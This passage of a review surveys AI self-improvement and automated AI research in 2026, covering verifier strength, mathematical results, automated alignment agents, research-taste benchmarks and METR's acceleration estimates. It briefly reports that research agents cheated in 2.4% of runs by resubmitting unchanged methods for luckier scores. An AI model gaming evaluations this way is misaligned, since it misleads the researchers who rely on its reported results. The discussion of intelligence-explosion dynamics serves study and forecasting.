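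The A-Evolve-Training system ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. It chose data and training recipes, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, placing eighth out of about 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while the external score wasn't improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. It could do this only because it had an external score for comparison. People had also set the goal and the range of options.

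The second premise applies most strongly to choosing a goal. Chen, Wang and Qu divide this work into two parts. The first is evaluating a proposed direction, which resembles checking and can be tested. The second is coming up with directions and noticing when a question that still scores well is no longer worth answering. A verifier doesn't help with the second part, because it only checks answers to a given question.

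### Does self-improvement follow the strength of the check?

In the papers that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, self-improvement was stronger with higher-ranked checks. The ranking runs from a model's own confidence at the bottom to proof checkers at the top. People use the lower-ranked checks despite their faults because they cover more tasks.

Self-improvement may seem to work best on checkable tasks partly because researchers have tested it there most. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 self-improving systems, of which 31 were tested against a target that a machine can check and 14 against an open one. Experiments on checkable tasks are quick and publishable, so these tasks would collect more successes even if self-improvement worked equally well elsewhere. The 2026 evidence on mathematics and AI research is a partly separate test of the pattern.

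#### Mathematics

Mathematics has the strongest checks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

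Readers of those papers need to trust only that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim. Mathematicians have to read the rest, as they did for an earlier result listed on OpenAI's *Milestone* page, the May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem.

Proving a theorem doesn't improve the model that proved it, so these results are not self-improvement. But they weaken the worry that the supply of correct mathematics to train on is limited to what people already know. Models can now produce proofs that no person had found, and verified proofs can serve as training data, as they did in Bailey and colleagues' self-play.

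#### Research with a measurable goal

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

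For seven of the ten problems, the study also included ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. This result may be more telling, because it suggests that choosing a direction wasn't what held them back when the goal was measurable.

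When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also came close to having a model family improve itself. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and with about 2,400 examples the early version approached the released model's scores on the ten problems. People had chosen those problems and built the benchmarks.

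*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks sets an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data or training a language model. The model being tested designs experiments, a separate, fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Twenty-four experts were given the same tasks, and the best expert attempt on each is the baseline. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

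Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it did in about 17 hours of computing what took the experts 40 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The same runs show no such acceleration in the quality of a model's final result, which has doubled relative to the expert's every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach expert-level results much sooner within a run, but how far they end up beyond those results is still growing at the old rate. Whether AI is getting better at research faster than before therefore depends on whether speed or final quality matters more.

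The models also improved mostly by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. This fits the sceptical view, but the human experts produced nothing new by this standard either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified one.

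One of their experiments comes close to a controlled test of the survey's claim. For four tasks, they withheld the scoring function and the validation data and told the model only that someone would score its work. The table shows the compute multipliers:

| Model | Score available | Score withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Removing the outside score cut both models' efficiency by half or more, consistent with the survey's ranking, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score in both conditions, so the right-hand column probably understates the models' efficiency relative to people's. The difference between the two models was larger than the effect of the score. Opus 5.0 without a score was almost four times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with one, which supports the reply that a new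 model can matter more than a better loop.

#### Judging research ideas

Models do worst at judging ideas before anyone has tried them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

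With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so a result slightly below 50% could be due to chance. People are not reliable judges of proposals either. The researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs before they discussed their disagreements. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. Human research evidently makes progress with rather weak judgment of ideas, because experiments later correct it. An AI system could do the same if it could run enough experiments.

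Other tests give similar results. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to judge proposals reconstructed from 1,099 conference submissions. Measured against expert judgments, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. If half the proposals were sound, selecting with this judge would raise the sound share to just 51%. With a harsher prompt, the model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected a quarter of the sound ones, which would raise the sound share to 63%. Chen, Wang and Qu report that the benchmark found the same bias toward judging proposals sound in twelve frontier models.

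*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can write good proposals. Agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people in the field published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know each proposal's source rated the AI ones lowest on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

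These three tests measure agreement with experts, not whether the ideas later worked. A model with better judgment than the experts would therefore lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. This seems unlikely while models score near chance, but it would make the benchmarks hard to interpret later.

#### How well the ranking fits

The cases broadly fit the survey's ranking. Models have done best where a program can check a proof or score an experiment, and worst where only human opinion is available. But the tasks differ in many ways besides how their results are checked, and several of the cases measure research ability rather than self-improvement.

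AI agents also do poorly at some checkable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Tests can check serving code at least as well as they can check monitoring, so the strength of the check can't explain the difference. A system can use a check to find out whether it has succeeded, but it must still be able to do the task.

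The difference between measurable and unmeasurable goals may matter most for safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The ten alignment problems that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied are ones that benchmarks can score. If AI speeds up whatever work a program can measure, AI capabilities could advance faster than the methods for judging whether AI systems are safe.

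### The overall pace

AI systems already speed up AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

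Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where good checks exist, so it isn't evidence that judgment has improved on other tasks.

At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI measured success only on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so some of the increase may come from researchers learning to choose suitable tasks.

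The pace of improvement can double without leading to an explosion. Suppose an improvement that used to take 12 months now takes six. If nothing else changes, another one of the same size will arrive every six months. In an explosion, the next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, and every later improvement would fit into the same year until the process hit some limit. A single estimate of the current pace isn't enough to tell which will happen. Jafari and colleagues, whom Chen, Wang and Qu cite, derive conditions under which physical limits rule out an explosion.

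One possible limit is the work that AI hasn't sped up. Thomas Kwa of METR finds that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding has a capped effect. If researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work that can't go faster, even instant coding can only double their output. Kwa presents the assumptions as his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

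Computing power for experiments is another limit. Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether research labour can replace it. In their basic model it can, so a large number of AI systems doing research could keep accelerating progress on fixed hardware. When they took into account the size of the largest training runs, labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of computing power would soon hold back any extra researchers. Chen, Wang and Qu regard which of these results is right as the main empirical question about whether an intelligence explosion is feasible.

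TasteVal provides a small test of the same question. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments, which reduced the computing power it needed to reach a given score by a factor of 1.38. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Models are also getting better at predicting results without running the experiment. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by late 2030. Both findings suggest that thinking can replace some experiments, at least on tasks that fit on a single GPU.

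When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better research judgment alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that judgment improves as fast in frontier research as it does on eight tasks designed to give quick and clean scores. In frontier research, experiments are large and results are slow and ambiguous.
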